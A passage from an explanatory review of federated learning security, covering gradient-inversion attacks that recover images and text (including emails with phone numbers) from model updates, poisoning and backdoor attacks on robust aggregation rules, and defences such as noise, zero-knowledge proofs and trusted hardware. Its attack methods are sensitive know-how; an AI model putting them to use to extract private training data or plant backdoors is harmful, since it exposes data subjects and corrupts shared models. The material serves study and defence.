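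| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible picture, with fixed statistics only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | Not applicable | 0.91 | Nothing recognisable |

With current statistics, the scores of YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet are close to chance, and so is DETR's single score. Fixed statistics made YOLOv8-nano vulnerable, but engineers don't normally train it that way. They usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with fixed statistics, and the attack failed on both.

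A low score doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Two classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.09 and 0.01 on small photographs, yet the search recovered the photographs only when it started close to them. Valadi and colleagues think many different pictures fit these gradients about equally well.

Valadi and colleagues then attacked five modern classifiers at a standard resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack recovered at most traces of colour from four of them. It recovered the rough structure of the picture from the fifth, Swin-T, but adding a second picture to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. They conclude that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely in modern configurations, even from a single image, although Swin-T is a partial exception.

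Each result comes from one target picture, so the tests don't show how often attacks succeed. For the five classifiers, the researchers chose the picture that leaked most from Swin-T, and the others might have leaked more from a different picture. Small changes in design also mattered. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T became fully vulnerable when adapted to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The older ResNet-18 leaked recognisable pictures from a batch of 16 if it normalised signals before each convolution, but not if it normalised them afterwards. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging systems resemble the vulnerable designs, so hospitals can't assume that the reassuring results apply to their own systems.

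*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* also found that search-based attacks work less well on more complex networks. They reconstructed a single picture from a ResNet-50 less successfully than 64 pictures from the smaller ResNet-18. Trained models leaked less than untrained ones because their gradients for different pictures are more alike. Batches with several pictures of the same class were harder to separate for the same reason.

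The paper also derives a limit on the reconstruction error. Part of this limit grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of pixel values. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the pixels by 49 and that part of the limit by 7. However, the proof assumes the mismatch has a single minimum, while the paper attributes the failures on complicated networks to searches that get stuck in local minima. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

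Valadi and colleagues say that two other reviews from 2025 support them, both finding gradient inversion much more constrained in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied. The reviews are *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* by Du and colleagues and *Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* by Carletti and colleagues. Carletti and colleagues also observed that newer attacks still match gradients much as the first one did in 2019 and differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows or can do.

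The conclusion about images excludes malicious servers, which can alter the model to make it leak. It also excludes attacks that use learned priors, which are networks trained on similar pictures that guide the search towards plausible results. One such attack, GradViT, reconstructed 224-by-224-pixel pictures from an image transformer. Valadi and colleagues reply that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may have no similar data. That is more convincing for rare medical scans than for ordinary photographs, because anyone can download networks trained on ordinary photographs. Valadi and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of data, including the tabular patient records in the Swedish pilot.

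### Why words can leak exactly

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 in a small model and several thousand in a large one. The vocabulary is limited, so an attacker can test every token in it against a gradient, but has no comparable list of candidates for an image.

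DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, is based on this test. A transformer multiplies the token vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix $Z$, by a weight matrix $W$ to get a result $Q$. The gradient for $W$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors. Suppose the hidden dimension is three and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The attacker can read this rule off the gradient and check the vocabulary against it. A token with embedding (1, 1, 0) fails, because 2 + 1 is not 0, so the client didn't use it.

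If the client's text also contained that third token, weighted sums of the three embeddings could produce any list of three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary would pass the test. According to *TIGER*, the test works when the total number of tokens is smaller than the hidden dimension and the error signals don't duplicate one another. With a hidden dimension of 768 and sentences of 16 tokens, it stops working at 48 sentences.

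Below that limit, DAGER can also put the tokens in order. In models that generate text from left to right, the internal representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can build a sentence one token at a time and test each extension against the gradient of a later layer.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, loosen the test to handle larger batches. Their attack ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient, builds many candidate sentences from the best ones, and selects the few whose gradients together come closest to the observed total. They tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They scored the overlap in wording and order, with 100 for a perfect match. With 16 reviews in a batch, their attack scored 76 and DAGER 32. Sixteen reviews could contain up to 8,192 tokens,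 twice the hidden dimension, so exceeding the limit doesn't rule out partial recovery. Li and Li report that the attack still recovered some meaningful text with 128 reviews, and that it also worked when clients took several local steps.

### Recovering sentences from a sum

These attacks assume a server that sees one client's update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) instead made the attacker an honest-but-curious client, which subtracts its own update and sees only the average of the others. In their main test, four other clients each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to 16 tokens each. The average therefore covered 4 × 32 × 16 = 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the hidden dimension (768) of the model, Pythia-160M.

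The attack repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. **Find the tokens.** Only the embeddings of tokens in the clients' text have a non-zero gradient. This identified 866 of the 921 different tokens, with no false ones.
2. **Propose sentences.** The attacker builds sentences from these tokens and keeps the most promising beginnings at each step. The gradient of the model's output layer gives evidence about which token followed a given beginning. The attacker combines this with the model's own estimate of what sounds fluent. Without the gradient evidence the attack recovered nothing, and without the fluency estimate it recovered 48 sentences.
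3. **Verify.** For each token in a proposed sentence, the attacker computes the gradient that the sentence would have caused and finds the multiple of it that best fits the observed gradient. If all 128 sentences carried equal weight, a real sentence would give 1/128, or about 0.008, at every token that no other sentence contains. A false one might give 0.008, 0.03 and −0.01. The attack accepts a sentence only if at least three tokens fit well and give nearly the same multiple. One of them must be near the end, so that the attack doesn't mistake half a sentence for a whole one.
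4. **Subtract.** The attacker removes the accepted sentences' gradients from the average and starts again. A token that two sentences shared may now belong to only one, which makes that sentence easier to verify.

The first pass recovered 51 sentences, and seven later passes added 49, for a total of 100 out of 128 (78%). Every sentence the attack accepted in this test had every token correct. The attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a full postal address from a similar average over private emails of the energy company Enron.

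The attack gets past the hidden-dimension limit because the verification step also uses a wider part of the network. Pythia and GPT-J have a parallel design, in which one part of the first layer processes each token independently of its neighbours. The attacker can compute that part's internal signals for every token and solve linear equations for each token's gradient. The solution is unique only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the width of that part, which is 3,072 in Pythia-160M. The main test used 921 tokens, which is above the hidden-dimension limit of 768 but well below 3,072.

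In many other models, which have a sequential design, neighbouring tokens affect those signals, so the equations no longer hold. Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version of the attack on one of these models, GPT-2. Over twelve tests it accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them exactly right, and it accepted none in the largest tests. On the larger Mistral-7B, which is also sequential, it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences.

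The attack was also less accurate on longer text. With Pythia-160M and 32 emails from four clients, it recovered every email word for word when the researchers cut them to between 16 and 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the sentences that the attack accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens only 67%. Recovery also fell as the number of sentences grew. With 512 sentences of 16 tokens, or 8,192 tokens in all, the attack recovered between 8% and 15%, depending on the dataset, and in still larger averages recovery fell towards zero. A Gboard round that sums updates from 6,500 phones is far outside the range where the attack has worked, but a few law firms or clinics tuning a model together could be inside it.

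Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in their tests. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence when the model is learning to predict the next token, so even a nearly perfect reconstruction counts as a failure. They also had to write their own version of SOMP because they didn't have the original code. On scores that give credit for partial matches, the new attack still led in almost all settings.

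### Noise, clipping and substitute words

In the main test by Shrikanth and colleagues, every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to none. This fits how the attack works, since verification requires a close match that small errors in a gradient can spoil. Clipping left recovery at 100, because it only rescales an update and the attacker already estimates a scaling factor for each sentence.

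Recovery also fell to zero with FedAdam, a server rule that adjusts each parameter's step separately, which distorts the proportions between gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

DAGER's history is a reason for similar caution about noise. Its strict test also fails when a client adds a little noise or just rounds its gradients to 16-bit numbers. *TIGER* instead searches for the embeddings closest to the directions in the gradient, using evidence from fifteen layers. The table shows how much of the wording each attack recovered from 16-token sentences, using Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The scores run from 0 to 100 and ignore word order.

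| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, one sentence | TIGER, one sentence | TIGER, eight sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

A defence that stops one attack completely may hardly affect the next. But TIGER weakens quickly when a batch contains several sentences, and a score near 20 may come largely from common words such as "the". The experiment tested noise only up to a level of 0.001, although the model's accuracy on a quiz held up until the noise exceeded 0.01. A client could therefore have added ten times as much noise with little apparent loss of accuracy. TIGER also depends on the hidden-dimension limit, and its tests assume that the attacker knows how many sentences there are and how long each one is.

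None of these tests of added noise on text measures a formal privacy guarantee. Li and Li leave a full test of their attack against differential privacy to future work.

Feng and colleagues' defence changes the text instead of the gradient. Before training, it replaces each token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning. It rejects candidates that share a dictionary form with the original, as "went" does with "go", or that have too many of the same neighbours in the embedding space. From the remaining tokens, it picks a combination that keeps the model's internal signals close to those for the original text. An attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly then recovers the substitutes rather than the original text.

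In tests by Feng and colleagues, the strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the defence still worked against attackers who knew exactly how it operated. In the best results they highlight, models trained on the altered text performed about as well as models trained on the original. Unlike differential privacy, the defence doesn't provide a limit that holds against every future attack. But it needs no noise in the gradient, which could make it useful to small groups that can't average the noise away.

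### Reconciling the evidence on images and text

The reassuring results on images come from attacks that search for a picture, while the alarming results on text come mostly from attacks that use algebra to narrow down the possible words and then check their guesses. Because the attacks differ, the two sets of results are compatible, but they don't show that only text is at risk.

*SPEAR++* (2025) uses algebra to recover a client's pictures from the gradient of a fully connected layer. The layer's activation function sets negative signals to zero, so about half of the layer's error signals are zero. The gradient is the product of these error signals and the pictures, but infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product. The attack looks for the pair in which one factor contains many zeros, because a wrong pair is very unlikely to have them. With 4,000 neurons in the layer, it recovered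 batches of 150 small photographs almost perfectly in all 100 trials. With batches of 210, the success rate was 7% with one search method and 77% with another.

This attack also worked under realistic training conditions. When each client made 15 passes over 150 photographs in batches of 30 (75 local steps), the attack still produced good reconstructions in 92% of trials. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* recommends larger batches and several local steps as a defence, which works against search-based attacks but is much less reliable against algebraic ones. Shrikanth and colleagues likewise found that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps.

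Some algebraic attacks work without a malicious server, although Valadi and colleagues and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* largely set such attacks aside because they associate them with servers that tamper with the model. SPEAR++ is one, but to recover the pictures themselves it needs a fully connected layer at the start of the network, and modern image networks rarely have one. *TIGER* mentions another, APRIL, which recovers a single input exactly from a transformer's gradients with an honest-but-curious server. Valadi and colleagues' finding that a single picture is safe in ViT-B/16, an image transformer, therefore applies to gradient matching, not to every attack that such a server could try.

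Running the algebraic attacks on the same modern image networks, with many target pictures, would show how much of the difference comes from the data type and how much from the method. The text attacks also need tests closer to ordinary practice. Shrikanth and colleagues assume that clients update the whole model, but clients that use LoRA usually send no gradients for the embeddings or the output layer, so the attack would lose the evidence its first two steps rely on.

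Neither body of evidence settles the Swedish case. With only two participants, each provider could subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's update exactly, so the authority had reason to worry about leaks between them. Many fields in a patient record, such as sex or a diagnosis code, have few possible values, which an attacker could test much as DAGER tests words. If the shared model was a small fully connected network, SPEAR++ would be a better guide to the risk than the tests on modern image classifiers. But patient data could be much harder to recover from an update that combines many patients and many local steps. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided each project assesses its own privacy risks.

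## Can a server reject bad updates it is not allowed to read?

A server has to look at an update to filter it out as poisoned, but secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. *EIFFeL* (2021), which presents a system that tries to both keep updates private and filter out poisoned ones, explains that masking lets a client submit an update designed to poison the model without being detected. In the earlier example of masking, the server learned that two clients' values added up to 19. The values were 7 and 12, but −81 and 100 would have given the same sum.

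In principle, cryptography makes it possible to filter updates that nobody can read. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why this takes so much computation. Most filters sort values or make decisions that depend on them. An ordinary program that sorts five numbers takes different steps for different numbers, so anyone who watched the steps would learn something about the numbers. A program that keeps them secret has to take the same steps every time, so even comparing two values takes as much computation as the worst case. A median needs many such comparisons for each of perhaps millions of parameters. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, call the overhead of existing filters prohibitive in this setting.

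How much a federation gives up by hiding updates depends on how well the filters work when the server can read everything.

### The main robust rules

The **coordinate-wise median** replaces the mean of each parameter with its median. If $\Delta_{k,j}$ is the change that client $k$ sends for parameter $j$, the new change is

$$\mathrm{median}(\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j})$$

Suppose five equally weighted clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 20.84 and the median is 1.1.

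The **trimmed mean** sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b}\Delta_{(i),j}$$

where $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With $b = 1$, it drops 0.9 and 100, and the result is again 1.1.

**Krum** selects one client's whole update and discards the others. The server assumes that at most $c$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and chooses

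$$\arg\min_{\Delta_i}\sum_{\Delta_j \in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-c-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. In the example, with $c = 1$, that means two neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.02, while 100 scores about 19,500. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then applies a form of trimmed mean to them.

**Norm clipping** shrinks any update longer than a limit $L$ and then averages:

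$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \Delta_k \min\Big(1, \frac{L}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\Big)$$

With a limit of 1.5, the value 100 becomes 1.5 and the average is 1.14.

**FLTrust** requires the server to hold a small, clean dataset. The server trains on it to produce its own update $\Delta_0$, then gives each client a trust score $S_k = \max(0, \cos\theta_k)$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the client's update and the server's. The result is

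$$\frac{1}{\sum_k S_k}\sum_k S_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

If a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0), FLTrust gives a client that sends (2, 0) a score of 1 and a client that sends (3, 4) a score of 0.6. A client that sends (−50, 0) gets zero because its update points the opposite way. FLTrust then rescales the two accepted updates to length 1, giving (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and averages them, weighted by score, to get (0.85, 0.3).

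The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare clients' updates with one another. Clipping needs only one update and a limit, so it is much easier to enforce on updates the server can't read.

### Updates inside the honest spread

These rules work well when the attacker sends 100. If the attacker sends 0.8 instead, the median of all five values is 1.0, whereas the median of the four honest values is 1.05. The attacker has moved the result with a value that is hardly suspicious, since an honest client sent 0.9. Any value up to 1.0, including 0.9 itself, would have had the same effect on the median.

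A shift of 0.05 in one parameter does little harm, but an attacker can shift every parameter at once. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that does this without knowledge of the honest clients' data. The attacker calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across the clients it controls. Those clients then all send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that a few honest clients' values lie further from the mean.

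In Baruch and colleagues' example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients and needs two more for a majority. If two honest values lie beyond the malicious one, the other 24 lie below it, and the attacker's value becomes the median. The researchers calculate that $z$ can be as high as 1.75, since 96% of a normal distribution, or 48 of 50 clients, lies below that point. But only 26 clients are honest, so only one honest value can be expected to lie beyond 1.75. The formula in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, uses only the honest clients and gives about 1.43. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 or less in their experiments.

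On CIFAR-10, with evenly shuffled data and a fifth of the clients malicious, shifting the malicious updates by one standard deviation reduced accuracy under all four aggregation rules. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. The attack removed 66% of that under Krum (leaving about 20% accuracy), 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain mean. The plain mean did best because averaging diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while Krum tended to select a malicious update and use it whole.

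Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by a small bright square, using 24% of clients and a shift of just 0.2 standard deviations. The backdoor worked on 95% of marked pictures under Krum and 81% under the trimmed mean, but on only 7% under the plain mean. The plain mean is still not a defence, because an attacker who suspects that the server uses it can have one client send an extreme value, such as 100.

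*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks designed for particular aggregation rules. The attacker tries to push each parameter in the opposite direction to the one honest clients would move it. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest value. Against Krum, they send nearly identical updates, so that each has close neighbours and Krum picks one of them.

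Fang and colleagues tested 100 clients with uneven data, 20 of them malicious, and gave the server the advantage of knowing how many were malicious. The attacker knew only the data on its own clients. On handwritten digits, the attack raised a neural network's error rate from 11% to 75% with Krum, from 6% to 28% with the median and from 6% to 14% with the trimmed mean. Plain label flipping left the error rate at 10% with Krum and 7% with the trimmed mean. All three rules came with mathematical guarantees, but Fang and colleagues point out that the guarantees on error rates ignore constant factors, so an error a hundred times as large would satisfy the same guarantee.

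Both studies mostly assume that about a fifth of clients are malicious. In a network of ten hospitals that is only two clients, but in a network of phones it is an implausibly large number. In the tests by Baruch and colleagues, however, 5% of clients were enough to cut Krum's accuracy by a third.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round, as in a federation of institutions. The table gives average accuracy under attacks meant to degrade the model, when clients sent one gradient per round.

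| Rule | Digits, even data | Digits, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

On uneven data, Krum did worse than no defence on both datasets. Several local steps per round helped on CIFAR-10, where the median reached 71.0% on uneven data. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available when clients' data differ.

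FLTrust is the obvious exception, but its server had a clean dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. A company training a keyboard model, or a group of hospitals studying a rare disease, often turns to federated learning because it has no such dataset. FLTrust also ignores any client, even an honest one, whose update points more than 90 degrees away from the server's, so a clean but unrepresentative dataset would cause it to ignore honest clients whose data isn't represented.

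The aggregation rules ranked differently against backdoors. On the digits, data poisoning (mostly backdoors) succeeded 77% of the time against the plain mean, 29% against Krum and 19% against FLTrust. Norm clipping, the easiest rule to enforce without reading updates, made almost no difference, with attacks succeeding 76% of the time.

The results from 2026 are mostly similar. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) mixed six kinds of attack among 25 clients. Every rule lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and again when the number of attackers rose from 6 to 12. However, *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (November 2026) presents a rule called FedTether, which was the only one to withstand every attack in the paper's tests. It needs no trusted dataset and was built for devices with uneven data.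 But Fang and colleagues broke published rules by designing attacks for them, and FedTether will have to withstand attacks designed for it too.

### Honest minorities that look like attackers

Most guarantees for robust aggregation rules assume that honest updates cluster tightly around a shared mean, according to *SpectralKrum* (2025). When each client has data from only a few classes, even honest clients' gradients point in different directions. This helps the attacker, because if the standard deviation of honest values doubles, a malicious value 1.43 standard deviations from the mean can be twice as far away without looking more unusual.

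Robust aggregation also harms honest clients. Suppose ten equally weighted hospitals train a model. Eight treat mainly adults and send 0.1 for some parameter, and two children's hospitals send 0.9. The mean is 0.26. The median is 0.1, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops two values from each end. Krum would pick an update from one of the eight. The model learns nothing about this parameter from the children's hospitals, although nobody has attacked it. If the server relaxes the rule to accept their updates, it would also accept updates from two attackers who send 0.9.

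An attacker can even send a valid update. In the mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues included, malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. A test that examines each update separately can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that a size limit can't block backdoors that target rare inputs without also stopping the model from learning honest but unusual data. A model has to memorise some rare examples to serve unusual users, and these backdoors rely on that ability.

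### Proofs that a hidden update is small

A client can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. In *RoFL*, each client sends a commitment to every parameter, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it afterwards. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the values are within a limit and reveals nothing else about them. If the proof fails, the server discards the update.

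Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, show how the arithmetic can work. Clients first turn their parameters into whole numbers. To prove that an update $x$ is no longer than $B$, the client finds four whole numbers such that

$$B^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

Every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares, so the client can do this if and only if $x$ is within the limit. With $B = 5$, the update (1, 2) has a squared length of 5, which leaves 25 − 5 = 20, and 20 is 16 + 4 + 0 + 0. The update (4, 4) has a squared length of 32, which leaves 25 − 32 = −7, and no squares add up to a negative number. The client also has to prove that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap round. If arithmetic wrapped round at 100, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 100, which would count as zero.

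These proofs require a lot of computation for a phone. Lycklama and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds to prove a limit on 8,192 parameters, on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so their largest test model, with 818,000, would take about nine minutes per round without shortcuts. One shortcut is to check only a random selection of parameters, which the server announces after the client has committed to its update. If 1% of the parameters break the limit, 500 random checks miss all of them only 0.7% of the time, but they would usually miss a single bad parameter. The shortcut also works only for limits on individual parameters, not on the update's total length, because one huge value could make the computed length wrap round.

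The server also has to choose the limit. Honest updates shrink as training converges, so a limit that fits the early rounds lets an attacker send updates that are too large in later ones. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths clients report. This reveals the length of each client's update to the server, which they consider a minor loss of privacy.

In their tests, the limit stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times. It was less effective against larger groups of attackers. When attackers held about 27% of the places in each round, the model still mistook ordinary sevens for ones more than half the time. The proof covers only the size of an update, not its direction or purpose, so a client can still submit the value 0.8 or slowly build up a backdoor for rare inputs over many rounds.

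Later systems differ mainly in how much work they require and in what happens when a client cheats. In *RoFL*, a client that tampers with its masks can force the server to abandon the round. *EIFFeL* removes bad updates and continues the round. It can enforce any check that applies to one update at a time, which could include FLTrust's comparison with the server's own update. With 100 clients, 10% of them poisoning, it trained a digit classifier to normal accuracy at 2.4 seconds per round. But Ma and colleagues point out that each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

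*Armadillo* also still works when clients cheat, and needs three exchanges of messages per round. An earlier system with the same guarantee, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. *Armadillo* protects privacy only against an honest-but-curious server. Ma and colleagues argue that *RoFL* has the same limit, because its claimed security against a malicious server has no valid proof once clients add the size check.

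Lesaignoux and colleagues instead have the server prove to outsiders that it filtered the updates honestly. The server compares each update's direction with that of the sum, drops the updates that disagree, and proves that it followed this rule without revealing which ones it dropped. Accuracy under attack fell by less than 4% on average. But the server reads every update. The researchers left out secrecy from the server because combining all three goals was too much for one article, which suggests that the field is far from a complete solution.

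### Filtering inside trusted hardware

A program in a trusted execution environment can read updates that its operator can't, so it can compute the median or run Krum without encrypted sorting. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention one such system, SEAR.

The hardware resolves the conflict between keeping updates private and inspecting them, but it doesn't make the filter better at recognising attackers. The value 0.8 still moves the median from 1.05 to 1.0 when the filter runs inside the chip. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer and accept the risk of side channels.

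Google's newer Gboard system also runs the training inside the hardware. A malicious phone therefore has no update to rewrite, which rules out model replacement. It can still poison the data by uploading false text, but this is a much weaker attack when the attacker controls few clients.

### Averaging in small groups

The server can also divide clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. It then sees each group's average but no individual update. If one group contains the five clients from the first example, its average is 20.84, and the server can reject the whole group. Doing so also discards four honest updates, and the server doesn't find out which client sent the bad one.

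Group size sets the balance between privacy and filtering. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random. With groups of five, about 42% of groups contain at least one attacker, so most group averages are clean and taking their median can work. With groups of ten, about 67% contain an attacker, and the median fails. But small groups give clients little privacy, as Shrikanth and colleagues showed by attacking an average over four clients.

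The closest method in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is bucketing, which averages random groups of updates and then, by default, applies Krum. It is meant to make uneven data look more alike, not to hide anything, and it ranked last of the 17 defences against attacks that spoil the model. Its average accuracy on digits was 38.5%, compared with 62.4% for the plain mean. Other group sizes or rules might do better, but this result counts against the approach.

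### Blockchain validation

Moore and colleagues favour blockchain as a defence. With a shared ledger, the federation no longer depends on one server that could fail or be malicious, and participants validate each block before adding it. They acknowledge that the heavy computation can exclude weak devices from training and that anyone can read the transactions on a public chain. A consortium chain, which restricts who may join and validate, would suit a group of hospitals better.

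A ledger can show which client sent an update and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the client trained honestly, so validators need a separate test of quality. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that divides clients into pools. In each pool, a coordinator called a miner averages the updates into a candidate model. The network then tests the candidates on a public validation set and adds the most accurate one to the chain.

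This method needs only one clean pool, whereas the median needs a majority of clean groups. If 100 clients, 10 of them attackers, are split randomly into ten pools, at least one pool is clean more than 99.9% of the time. But the network discards the other nine pools' work in that round. Like FLTrust, the method also depends on a public dataset that resembles the clients' private data.

An accuracy test won't expose a backdoor for green cars if the validation set contains few green cars, and the poisoned candidate may even be selected. García-Márquez and colleagues let designers replace accuracy with another test, but the designers would have to know what kind of backdoor to look for. Privacy also remains a problem because each miner receives the updates of every client in its pool. A miner that only computes an average could use secure aggregation instead, but this would only hide each client's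 update among those of a small group.

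## Do repeated rounds strengthen an attack or wash it out?

A small attack on one round of training might build up over hundreds of rounds, or honest clients might gradually undo it. Moore and colleagues claim, without an experiment, that undetected attacks grow stronger with repetition because they drain the system's resources. That may be true when an attacker floods a network with traffic, but drained resources wouldn't make a backdoor work better or help a server learn more about a client.

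They also borrow the frog-boiling attack, which supports the claim better. Chan-Tin and colleagues devised it against computer networks, and its name comes from the story that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. The attacker keeps every false message below the threshold at which the system would reject it, and the small errors add up. Moore and colleagues describe three versions for networks but don't test any of them on federated learning.

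### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose an attacker pushes one parameter by 0.01 in each round. If every push is in the same direction and nothing opposes it, the parameter moves by 10 after 1,000 rounds. If each push goes up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the parameter typically ends up $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$ from where it started.

Honest clients also pull the parameter back towards the value that suits their data. If 90% of the displacement $d$ survives each round, then

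$$d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + 0.01$$

and the displacement levels off at 0.1, where honest training removes 0.01 per round and the attacker adds 0.01. Once the attacker stops, the displacement halves in about seven rounds.

The result depends heavily on the share that survives each round. If honest clients hardly use the parameter and 99.9% survives, the total effect of the same pushes levels off at 10 instead of 0.1 and takes about 690 rounds to halve. An attacker can gain from repetition by always pushing in the same direction and by choosing parameters that honest training hardly changes. Researchers have built attacks based on both ideas.

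### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that aggregation rules without memory can't fully stop an attack coordinated over time. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum treat each round separately, so shuffling which client sent which update doesn't change their results.

An example with two federations, each with 100 clients and one parameter, shows why this matters. In the first, every client is honest and has a 10% chance of sending 1 in any round, otherwise sending 0, so the true average is 0.1. In the second, 80 honest clients always send 0, so the right answer is 0. The other 20 clients are attackers, and about ten of them send 1 in each round, with the exact number varying as it would by chance. The server receives the same mix of numbers in both federations. If it ignores who sent them,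 it has to give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them, no matter how many rounds it runs. Records of what each client sent would show that 80 clients in the second federation never send 1.

The theorem puts a floor under the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the model's expected error after $t$ rounds and the lowest possible error. On the right, $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ measures how much honest gradients vary, $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and $\Omega$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The floor doesn't depend on $t$, so longer training can't remove it. The theorem shows that such a problem exists for every rule without a memory, but a real training run may not behave this way. The abstract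 also says attacks eventually lead to "divergence", which is a stronger claim than the error staying above a floor.

Errors can build up in the same way without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the examples showed one digit and a quarter showed another. The median and Krum favoured the common digits in every round, and the model never got past 75% accuracy, the score it would get by learning only those two.

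Their remedy has two parts. First, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

Suppose honest values for a parameter vary with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker always sends a value 0.5 below their mean. In a single round, that value looks ordinary. Averaging across rounds with $\beta = 0.9$ cancels much of the chance variation in the honest values and reduces their standard deviation to about 0.23. The attacker's value is still 0.5 below the mean, which is now more than two standard deviations.

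Second, the server clips each client's distance from the previous round's result $v$, not its distance from zero:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (m_k - v)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_k - v\rVert}\Big)$$

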